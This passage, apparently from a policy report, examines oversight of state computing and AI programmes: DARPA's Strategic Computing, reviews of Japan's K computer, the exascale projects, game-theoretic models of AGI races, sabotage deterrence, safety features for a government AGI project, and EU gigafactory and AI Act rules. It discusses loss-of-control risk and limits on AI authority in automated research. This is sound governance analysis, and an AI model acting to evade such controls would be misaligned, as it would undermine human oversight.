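DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. The vehicle learned to follow roads at a test site but was never much use as a scout. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but did not enter service. The battle management work did better, producing planning tools that naval staff at Pearl Harbor tried. From 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding sharply, showing that the agency could and did stop work when the results were disappointing.

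### Could anyone trust these systems in a war?

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published the best-known critique of the programme, "Strategic Computing: An Assessment", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. They belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group began in 1981 among computer scientists who feared nuclear war, according to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020). Members read military planning documents and criticised them on technical grounds.

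The three critics argued that any computer system may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not anticipate. DARPA was offering AI as the solution to this problem. But the designers of an AI system also have to decide which facts matter and how to represent them, so the system has blind spots too, and they may be harder to find. The critics concluded that nobody should rely on such systems for decisions where a mistake could be devastating, and that promising otherwise gave the public a false sense of security.

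More testing would help less than one might expect. Suppose a system passes every one of a series of independent tests. To be 95 percent confident that its chance of failure is below some limit, the testers need roughly this many:

> tests needed, with no failures = 3 ÷ highest acceptable chance of failure

A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 tests without a failure. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet in use, and nobody can test in advance for the surprises of a nuclear war. The radar in DARPA's story could have passed 30,000 tests against aircraft that stayed together and would still have lost the four that split up.

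People also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, especially when they are tired and have minutes to decide. That is a good argument for a planning tool whose advice an officer can ignore, but a much weaker one for a system that acts before anyone can check it. DARPA had such a system in mind for defence against nuclear missiles, where it wrote that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems" because there would be so little time. Borning (1987) agreed that short warning times had already made computers unavoidable in nuclear forces, and described the false alerts that had resulted. In June 1980, for example, a faulty chip made American warning screens show incoming Soviet missiles. Officers checked other sensors and saw that there was no attack. An automated defence would have needed some other way to catch the error.

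No official body had to answer the critique, because the critics had no standing in the programme and DARPA's advisers were there to improve it. Other computer scientists discussed it in public. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in *Communications of the ACM*, called the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled but "basically sound".

Officials did eventually examine a closely related question about the missile shield President Reagan proposed in 1983. The organisation building it set up a panel on computing for battle management. In June 1985 one of the members, David Parnas, resigned and submitted eight short essays on why the software would not be trustworthy. He made the case to other computer scientists in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The rest of the panel thought the software was feasible if the system had a different design. In 1988 Congress's Office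 of Technology Assessment saw a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Unlike the panel, the office did not answer to the people building the shield, but it could only advise Congress and had no power to stop the project.

Independent experts were also hard to find. *Computing, research, and war* points out that the military had provided most of the funding for American AI research since around 1960. Anyone who knew enough to judge DARPA's plans had probably taken its grants or might want to. Suchman was still working on this problem forty years later. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines the Pentagon's requests for academic research proposals from 2007 to 2023.

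### An hour on the K computer

In 2006 Japan began developing the K computer, a national supercomputer. Its target was 10 petaflops, or ten quadrillion calculations a second, and first place in the world rankings in June 2011.

A Japanese law requires the government's science council to evaluate any new research project that will cost the state about 30 billion yen or more, and to publish the result. In 2005 the Council for Science and Technology Policy examined the plan for the K computer, then priced at 115.4 billion yen over seven years, and approved it. Another committee assessed the design in 2007 and again in 2009, when it reported that American supercomputers were advancing so fast that K would probably not be the first to reach its target, and that its planned mixture of two kinds of processor was not good enough. NEC, which was developing one of the two, withdrew that May for business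 reasons, and the designers went ahead with the other.

On 13 November 2009, Japan's newly elected government reviewed the K supercomputer at a public budget hearing, one of many intended to cut wasteful spending. Renho, a member of parliament, asked science officials on live television, "what's wrong with being the world's No. 2?" International Business Times' *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era* reported that another member said Japan would not become second-rate for lack of one computer. Computerwoche's *Japan may put brakes on fastest supercomputer project* (2009) reported that after about an hour the panel recommended freezing the money. The Japan Times' *Why do we have to aim for the world's No. 1* (2012) reported that Renho's question still troubled policymakers more than two years later.

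The verdict infuriated scientists, and physicists complained in a public statement that the panel had reached it without any specialist examination. In December four ministers overruled the panel and let the project continue with a changed plan. In the panel's comments, which the Cabinet Office of Japan lists beside the government's replies, one member compared the project to the old naval obsession with big ships and big guns. In response, the government delayed the 10-petaflop target from November 2011 to June 2012, cut 11 billion yen it had set aside to speed up development, and promised to connect K to smaller machines around the country to benefit more users.

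An hour of hostile public questioning did not delay the K computer, which took first place in June 2011 and reached 10 petaflops that November, the target date the government had given up. It had cost 111.1 billion yen by the end of the 2012 financial year, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. Either the 11 billion yen for speeding up the work had been unnecessary, or the engineers found another way to save time.

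The hearing shows what outside reviewers can do. The panel came from outside the science ministry and met in public before the budget decision. An hour was too short for a technical examination, which made the verdict easy to attack, but the panel did ask the basic question of why Japan needed to come first. The objections the government answered were about strategy, rank and users, and none was about what people might do with so much computing power.

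The government held a similar review of K's successor, later named Fugaku, in November 2015. This time it allowed 90 minutes and invited three outside experts as well as four assessors, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes.

### Exascale, EuroHPC and India

An exascale computer performs a quintillion calculations a second, a hundred times the target for Japan's K computer. The US Energy Department wanted such machines partly to preserve American leadership, and spent $1.8 billion over seven years on their software, according to the Exascale Computing Project (2024).

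The department checked this work carefully. Its advisory committee on scientific computing, ASCAC, reviewed the plans in 2015 by reading the preliminary design and talking to department staff, laboratories and other specialists. The department also ran what it calls independent project reviews before major approvals. In December 2019 its project assessment office spent three days reviewing the technical design and found nothing that needed correcting. These reviewers were independent of the project team but worked for the Office of Science, which was paying for much of the project.

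The Exascale Computing Project defined success exactly. One of its main targets required at least six of 11 scientific programs, such as simulations, to perform 50 times better than before on a chosen problem. By September 2023 the project had reported that it had met all its targets (Exascale Computing Project, 2023). Such a definition makes it hard for managers to disguise a failure and allows reviewers to work quickly.

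In Europe, the EuroHPC joint undertaking, a partnership of the EU, national governments and companies, buys supercomputers. The European Court of Auditors examines the annual accounts and underlying transactions of EuroHPC and similar bodies. In October 2025 it approved the 2024 accounts of all 11 joint undertakings, as ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025) reported. The court is the most independent reviewer in this group, because EuroHPC does not choose its members, pay them or edit their reports. But in these annual audits the court checks only whether EuroHPC spent its money lawfully and recorded it correctly.

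| Question | Fifth Generation workshop | K computer hearing | Exascale project reviews | European Court of Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | ICOT and MITI | The cabinet, outside the science ministry | The Energy Department | EU governments choose its members; the EU budget pays |
| What may it see? | Demonstrations and research results | Budget papers and officials' answers | Designs, costs and schedules | Accounts and transactions |
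| Does it report before the decision? | Only before the follow-on project | Yes | Yes | No, it reports after the financial year |
| Can it stop or delay? | No | No, ministers overruled it | The department can withhold approval | No |
| May it publish? | The workshop was closed, though reports came out later | Yes, it met in public | Through the department | Yes |

The two ministries responsible for India's National Supercomputing Mission, which is meant to reduce the country's reliance on imported machines, also oversee it. According to IMPRI's *National Supercomputing Mission (NSM) & High-Performance Computing in India* (2025), the ministries' senior civil servants co-chair the mission's steering committee, and a committee of scientists gives technical advice.

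A parliamentary committee does examine the whole budget of one of those ministries, which runs India's electronics and IT policy. In March 2026 the committee criticised the ministry for failing to get enough money from the finance ministry and for spending slowly on important technology schemes, the news site ThePrint reported. Slow spending can be a sign of bad management, but it can also mean that someone is checking the work, and officials who expect criticism for slow spending have a reason to check less. The Japanese committee that warned in 2009 that American machines were pulling ahead had a similar effect. Such reviewers can add to schedule pressure even though they have no stake in delivery.

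### Were the machines harmless?

One explanation for these arrangements is that the machines seemed to pose no direct hazard. A supercomputer in a locked hall uses a lot of electricity and might catch fire, but ordinary building rules cover those risks. If a project is late, overpriced or scientifically pointless, the public loses money, so it is reasonable to check for those faults and skip a safety review that would hardly reduce any risk.

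This explains K and the Fifth Generation project fairly well, but it fits the American machines less easily. El Capitan, one of the three exascale computers, does classified work on nuclear warheads so that the government can maintain them without test explosions. The US government also restricted supercomputer exports for decades, partly because other countries could use the machines to design nuclear weapons. Officials knew that a powerful computer could contribute to enormous harm. They treated this as a problem of security in the sense this report uses, which meant keeping the machines away from the wrong people, and they trusted their own laboratories to manage any other risks.

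The explanation does not fit Strategic Computing at all, because DARPA intended its systems for combat and expected some future ones to operate with almost no human involvement. A better explanation is that DARPA was only doing research. It would hand successful prototypes to the armed services, which would evaluate them like any other equipment, and safety could be considered at that stage. That was sensible for a self-driving vehicle on a test site in Colorado. Most of the prototypes never reached a deployment decision, so the arrangement was hardly tested.

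### When the product is a model

A programme can leave safety until deployment if deployment is separate from research and takes years. But a laboratory can put an AI model on the internet the same day it finishes training it, and an open release like that of Apertus is permanent.

The supercomputers are already being used to train AI models. In 2024 Japanese researchers released a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on Fugaku. A model that size was far behind the frontier in 2024 and added little danger. The Exascale Computing Project advertises Aurora, another of the American machines, as the world's fastest for AI, and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission now builds on the same laboratories. Reviewers approved these computers years before anyone decided what to train on them, so their approval cannot count as a safety review of the models.

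Performance targets also become a less reliable measure of success. Making a weather simulation run 50 times faster is useful and has few drawbacks. But if a ministry sets a target for a chemistry model, and the model becomes 50 times better at proposing molecules that act on the nervous system, the improvement would be useful both to a drug company and to someone who wanted to make a nerve agent. Reviewers using the exascale approach would record that the team had met its target, and might recommend more funding.

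The existing procedures would still be a convenient place to add a safety review. Exascale managers had to stop for approval at fixed points, and ICOT's managers planned each stage only after seeing the results of the last. A delivery body that has to wait for a budget review loses little time if someone tests its model for dangerous abilities during that review. Under a law passed in 2006, a separate registered body chose K's users, and a similar body could also require teams to have their models tested before release as a condition of using the machine. It would need staff who understood AI models and the power to refuse a team that the ministry was in a hurry to help.

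## The argument over speed in a state-led AI project, 2013 to 2025

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defines as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

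Under the recommendation, Congress would give government agencies the authority and money to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give a "DX Rating" to the items the project needs, so that suppliers fill those orders first. The recommendation does not mention a safety review.

Leaving review out may have been an oversight, but there is also an argument for doing it deliberately:

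1. A rival will build the technology anyway.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage.
3. Reviewing it for danger takes time.
4. A review therefore helps the rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the best case for a race of this kind before rejecting it.

### The case for speed

Supporters of a race can point to real Chinese plans. When campaigners called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). On this reasoning, if China will build such a system regardless, American restraint would affect only who owns it.

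Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no such race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their weights. They also argued that a rival's decision depends partly on what it sees, so a government that races because it expects a race may cause one. This second objection lasts longer than the first, which relies on evidence that goes out of date quickly.

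The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for the Commission. Several of its scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for making a government AGI project less dangerous.

The best reason to expect a lasting advantage is that AI may speed up AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival one year behind would be a decade behind at the old pace.

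Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counter that the size of the lead matters more than who is first. A country whose AI is at "level 30" might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, because spies can steal a model's weights. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level stops the best-resourced states. A government that fears losing its lead through theft would probably gain more from better security than from skipping a safety review.

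Review takes time, and safety work competes with other research for chips and staff. Supporters of speed also argue that safety researchers need the most capable models, so slowing development would slow their work too. But if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Some protections, such as new laws or an agreement with China, also take time to negotiate, however good the AI is.

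A safety review may delay a project by less than the review's full length, because reviewers can test one model while engineers work on the next. For a similar reason, the long pause in crewed flights after the Apollo fire delayed the Moon landing by less than the length of the pause. Even a real delay need not let a rival win, since a country with a one-year lead that loses two months to a review is still ten months ahead. Two countries level with each other have a harder choice, but the earlier break-even calculation still applies, because a race makes each month of delay more harmful without removing the benefit of finding a fault.

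Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the whole dispute into a payoff table. On the pro-race view, each of two countries gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing then pays better whatever the rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the lead may not last. (Only the order of these numbers matters.)

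They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but on the revised numbers a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore depends on showing that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They argue that it does, particularly if each side can check the other's compliance and punish cheating.

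### Sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues object to the Commission's proposal. They accept that superintelligence could be decisive, but argue that this is why China would not wait for the project to finish. Satellites could easily spot a huge computing site in the American desert, and many of the top researchers the project needed would be Chinese nationals.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a rival might respond, in escalating steps, to a state's bid for AI dominance. The rival might begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the data or weights so that the finished model performs poorly. It could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missile strikes on data centres or a wider conflict. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already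 exists between the leading AI powers.

This reply puts supporters of the Commission's project in a difficult position, because a large prize for winning gives rivals more reason to sabotage the leader, while a small one doesn't justify much risk. Hendrycks and colleagues still support some forms of competition, since they also want the United States to make more of its own chips and adopt AI weapons.

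Sabotage could fail as a deterrent in several ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms may eventually let developers build dangerous systems without a giant data centre to attack. Better cyberdefences could leave missiles as the only option, and a government might fire them because it misread what a rival was training. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them.

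There is now some evidence that data centres are military targets. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's use of drones against them. These attacks show that data centres are exposed in a conflict, but not that a state would start a conflict to stop a training run. Clancy and Naugle also list chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as possible targets, so guarding the buildings would not be enough.

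A foreign government that can wreck a project has a stronger veto than any reviewer had in the earlier programmes. But it would use that veto as readily against a safe project close to success as against a dangerous one, and it would know only what its spies had found.

### Racing to the precipice

The standard mathematical account of this kind of race is older than the current AI boom. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, asked how much safety competing teams would choose if the first to build a powerful AI gained a great deal. Their model works as follows:

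- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to *m*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

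The capability range *m* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *m* is large, the most skilled team will usually win anyway, so skimping on safety gains little.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.45. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.476. The other team's expected payoff drops to about 0.36, so it has a reason to cut too.

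The cuts stop when a team would lose as much by taking more risk as it would gain from winning more often. Lowering safety by a small amount *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *d*/*m*. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *dse*/*m*. The cost is that the team's AI is more likely to fail if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is *d*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice:

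> equilibrium safety = *m* ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

In the example, both teams end up at a safety level of 0.5, with an expected payoff of 0.25 each. If they could bind themselves to full safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. Safety falls to 0.2 with five teams and rises to 1 with two teams and an enmity of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for a capability range of 1:

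| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This makes it harder for a reviewer to publish safely. A report can describe a model's dangers without revealing how far ahead its developer is, but test results often show both.

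### What drives the result

The most important assumption is that safety reduces speed one for one, so each unit of safety takes a full unit off a team's score. If it took off only *k* units, a team would gain less by cutting safety, and equilibrium safety would be *m* ÷ (*k* × *n* × *e*). Halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 would therefore raise the two hostile teams' safety from 0.5 to 1. This is a good reason to design reviews that run alongside other work.

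The model also leaves out uncertainty about safety, which reviewers exist to reduce. Each team in the model knows exactly how safe its own AI is, whereas the engineers who approved Soyuz 1 did not know that its parachute would stick. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot watch each other, slow down together or stop when they see danger.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster leaves every team with zero, whoever caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this may not be a reason for caution. If a country would suffer equally from its own disaster and its rival's, the loss appears on both sides of the comparison between going first and going second, and cancels out.

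### Later models

Some later models vary the speed that teams gain by skipping safety precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety can be slightly or much faster, and they alone bear the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) spreads the race over many rounds. In each round, teams choose again whether to take precautions, and they share the profits in proportion to their speed. Skipping safety is less profitable in such a race if the speed gain is small and the team that takes the risk also suffers the consequences.

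Roussel and colleagues allow the cost of a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning safely. In their model, two states either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If a catastrophe is bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If it is less bad and the states are nearly level, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, and governments will act on their own estimates. Where lack of trust is the obstacle, inspectors whom both sides trust could make a pause possible.

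*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader can stop to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either racing or pausing can last, and the outcome depends partly on the firms' expectations.

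They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much to gamble. Firms that keep watching each other can also use it to detect cheating. National AI projects take years, so the newer model is probably the better guide.

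More danger does not always make competitors more cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers systems that remain dangerous even after their makers stop improving them. In that case, a high but constant risk cannot end the race, because stopping does not remove the risk. Competitors who already face severe danger may race for longer because they have less left to lose. Competitors slow down when each further step adds a lot of risk.

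Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with a binding agreement to slow down. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that suited their joint interest would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the model is not evidence for them, and the estimated effect of the rule depends on their being right.

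In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Safety audits that don't limit speed don't slow the race. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from a twentieth, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent. On these assumptions, a review that cannot delay anything could still improve safety, but most of the danger would remain.

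### A single, more careful project

A government could also use its control of a project to slow it down. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but notes that competition weakens companies' promises to pause. Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one limit for everyone working on the country's most advanced models.

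The 2013 formula supports this only in part. Safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so having fewer teams improves safety only if they don't become much more hostile. For example, three companies in two countries, with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 1, have an equilibrium safety of 0.67. If the two governments replace them with two national projects whose enmity is 1, safety falls to 0.5.

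Earlier programmes also show that officials can hurry without domestic competition. The Atomic Energy Commission had no domestic competitor when it approved the reactor near Detroit, and neither did Marshal Nedelin at Baikonur.

The Manhattan Project offers a more encouraging example. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable. Compton said three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. But both men were leaders of the project, and its secrecy gave the public no chance to object. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control.

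A single project would also concentrate power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a small group in control of AGI could use it to dominate everyone else, and that a race encourages secrecy, which keeps the public from holding its leaders to account. A national project might also hire most of the staff of the leading AI companies, leaving few independent critics who understood the work. DARPA's grants caused a milder version of this problem in the 1980s.

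### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features for a government AGI project:

- Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff could also dissent anonymously through a representative.
- Any technical employee could trigger an immediate halt to training. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.
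- A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or forbid the training and internal use of the largest models.
- An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether they worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics division would track foreign progress and plan for crises, including war threats, theft of the weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project.
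- A separate verification project would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI, perhaps through controls built into chips.
- A plan for automated research would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up the work.

Some of these features address the argument from rivalry. The geopolitics division would be separate from the teams building AGI because those teams might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The verification project would give both sides a way to slow down without having to trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions.

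The limit on automated research addresses a problem that earlier programmes did not have. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing the work. A review board designed for the pace of human researchers could then become a formality, even if its powers stayed the same.

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but does not say how many took part, who they were or where they disagreed. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that specialists support any particular feature. Most of the paper's stated support for the features comes from precedents, such as Toyota's policy of letting any production-line worker stop the line and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formal process for technical dissent.

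Three of the proposed bodies would review the project's safety:

| Question | Board | Internal audit team | Risk monitoring team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The president and Senate could choose members, as they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission; the plan does not settle its budget | The project, or the government through a special inspector general | The project |
| What may it see? | Data centres, information and staff | Safety procedures and how well they work | Reports of dangerous abilities |
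| Does it report before the decision? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, at each stage |
| Can it stop or delay? | Yes | No | No |
| May it publish? | The plan gives it no such right | Possibly, through an inspector general's reports to Congress, with secrets removed | The plan gives it no such right |

The board would be stronger than NASA's safety panel or the experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Before each major stage, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, so doubt would stop the project. The board's main weakness is secrecy. If the government pressed it to approve a risky model, the public might never find out.

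Hastings-Woodhouse expects the safety cases to cause long delays. Nobody can yet write a complete one for a model much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. The plan allows for this and recommends that the United States then tell China about the pause and begin work on a treaty. That conflicts with the Commission's aim of getting to AGI first. Congress could create both the project and the board, but it could also take away the board's powers if the board stopped the project.

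## AI programmes in Europe, China and the United Arab Emirates, 2023 to 2026

The European Union, China and the United Arab Emirates all want AI that depends less on foreign suppliers, and in each place an authority outside the body delivering the programme has some power of refusal. European regulators can order a company to withdraw a model, and Chinese officials can stop a chatbot from opening to the public. The American government decides whether the Emirates receives the chips. NASA's safety panel never had comparable powers. But officials designed each of these powers with particular harms in mind, which do not always include a model's ability to help make a weapon.

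### Europe's gigafactories

The EU plans to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the funding at up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. EuroHPC, which already buys Europe's supercomputers, opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. It expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the sites running within 18 months of their selection, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

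Industrial consortia, each led by a coordinator under European control, will build and run the sites. Governments will mostly be customers, buying a guaranteed share of the computing time for five years. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) caps the EU's contribution at 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment and requires national governments to at least match it.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) bases 40 percent of a bid's quality score on technical quality, 40 percent on finance and 20 percent on impact. Security, trustworthiness and user support together account for 15 of the 100 technical points, or 6 percent of the quality score, the same as speed on standard benchmarks. A separate score rewards size. A bidder for a medium site gets 25 points for promising 50,000 chips in the first phase and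 five for promising the minimum of 25,000. None of the technical, financial or impact criteria covers whether anyone will test the models trained at the site for dangerous abilities.

Bidders do have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and to screen everyone who asks for computing time. The screening concerns who the users are. A public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the countries paying for the site, must approve any sensitive access by foreign entities, any major change of ownership and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, wanted the selection to go further and assess whether non-European cloud companies would create dependencies. Its concern was also sovereignty. (Chips are a partial exception to that concern, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD,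 Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.)

This arrangement is defensible because a gigafactory's operator rents out machines and may know little about the models its customers train. The developer is better placed to test them, and the AI Act already regulates developers, so a second review could waste time. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform promises in *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* that AI developed at the sites will follow EU standards on safety and ethics. Whether that happens depends almost entirely on how much the Act covers.

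EuroHPC could require customers to test their most capable models before release without slowing the construction of its sites. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase and may add up to €4 billion for the expansion. With national governments matching both amounts, up to four-fifths of the public money is still to come. Each site must also pass a technical audit before it starts operating and another when it expands. EuroHPC could introduce the testing requirement at either audit.

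The case for requiring a test before release is strongest where the EU gives away computing time. The 2026 regulation lets the EU offer free time to projects building open frontier models, and requires the winners to make those models widely available. It does not require them to test the models first, although nobody can recall an open model once it is released. EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time, so it could probably add that requirement itself.

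Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU announced that it had moved the deadline to 3 December, and then that bidders for the four medium sites would have until 4 February 2027 so that national governments could finish their budget procedures.

### What the AI Act requires of a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Free, open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

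The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the models could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A gigafactory could reach that threshold quickly. Nvidia's H100 chip, the unit in which EuroHPC counts capacity, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second on paper and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run:

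> training time = 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (25,000 chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second) = 1 million seconds

This would take about 12 days at the smallest permitted first phase, or about four months for a customer with a tenth of the site. Any serious attempt to train a frontier model at a gigafactory would therefore trigger the heavier duties, if the Act applies to it.

Developers carry out the tests themselves, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detailed guidance. Signatories promise to send a report on a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, at about the time of release. They also promise to bring in outside evaluators in many cases. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined, but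 the Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed.

For the first year, the AI Office could talk to developers but not penalise them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also commission independent experts to evaluate a model, and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

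A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The office learns about a powerful model while the developer is still building it, which gives it time to ask questions, but its own evaluation is likely to come after release. Withdrawing the model at that point might still prevent most of the harm if people use it through the company's website, but would achieve very little if its weights can be downloaded.

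### Research, defence and the Commission's two jobs

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market, so universities do not have to follow product rules for every experiment. But a model can cause harm before anyone sells it, for example if someone steals its weights or if it acts in harmful ways while its developers use it internally. The duty to notify the Commission early addresses part of this risk.

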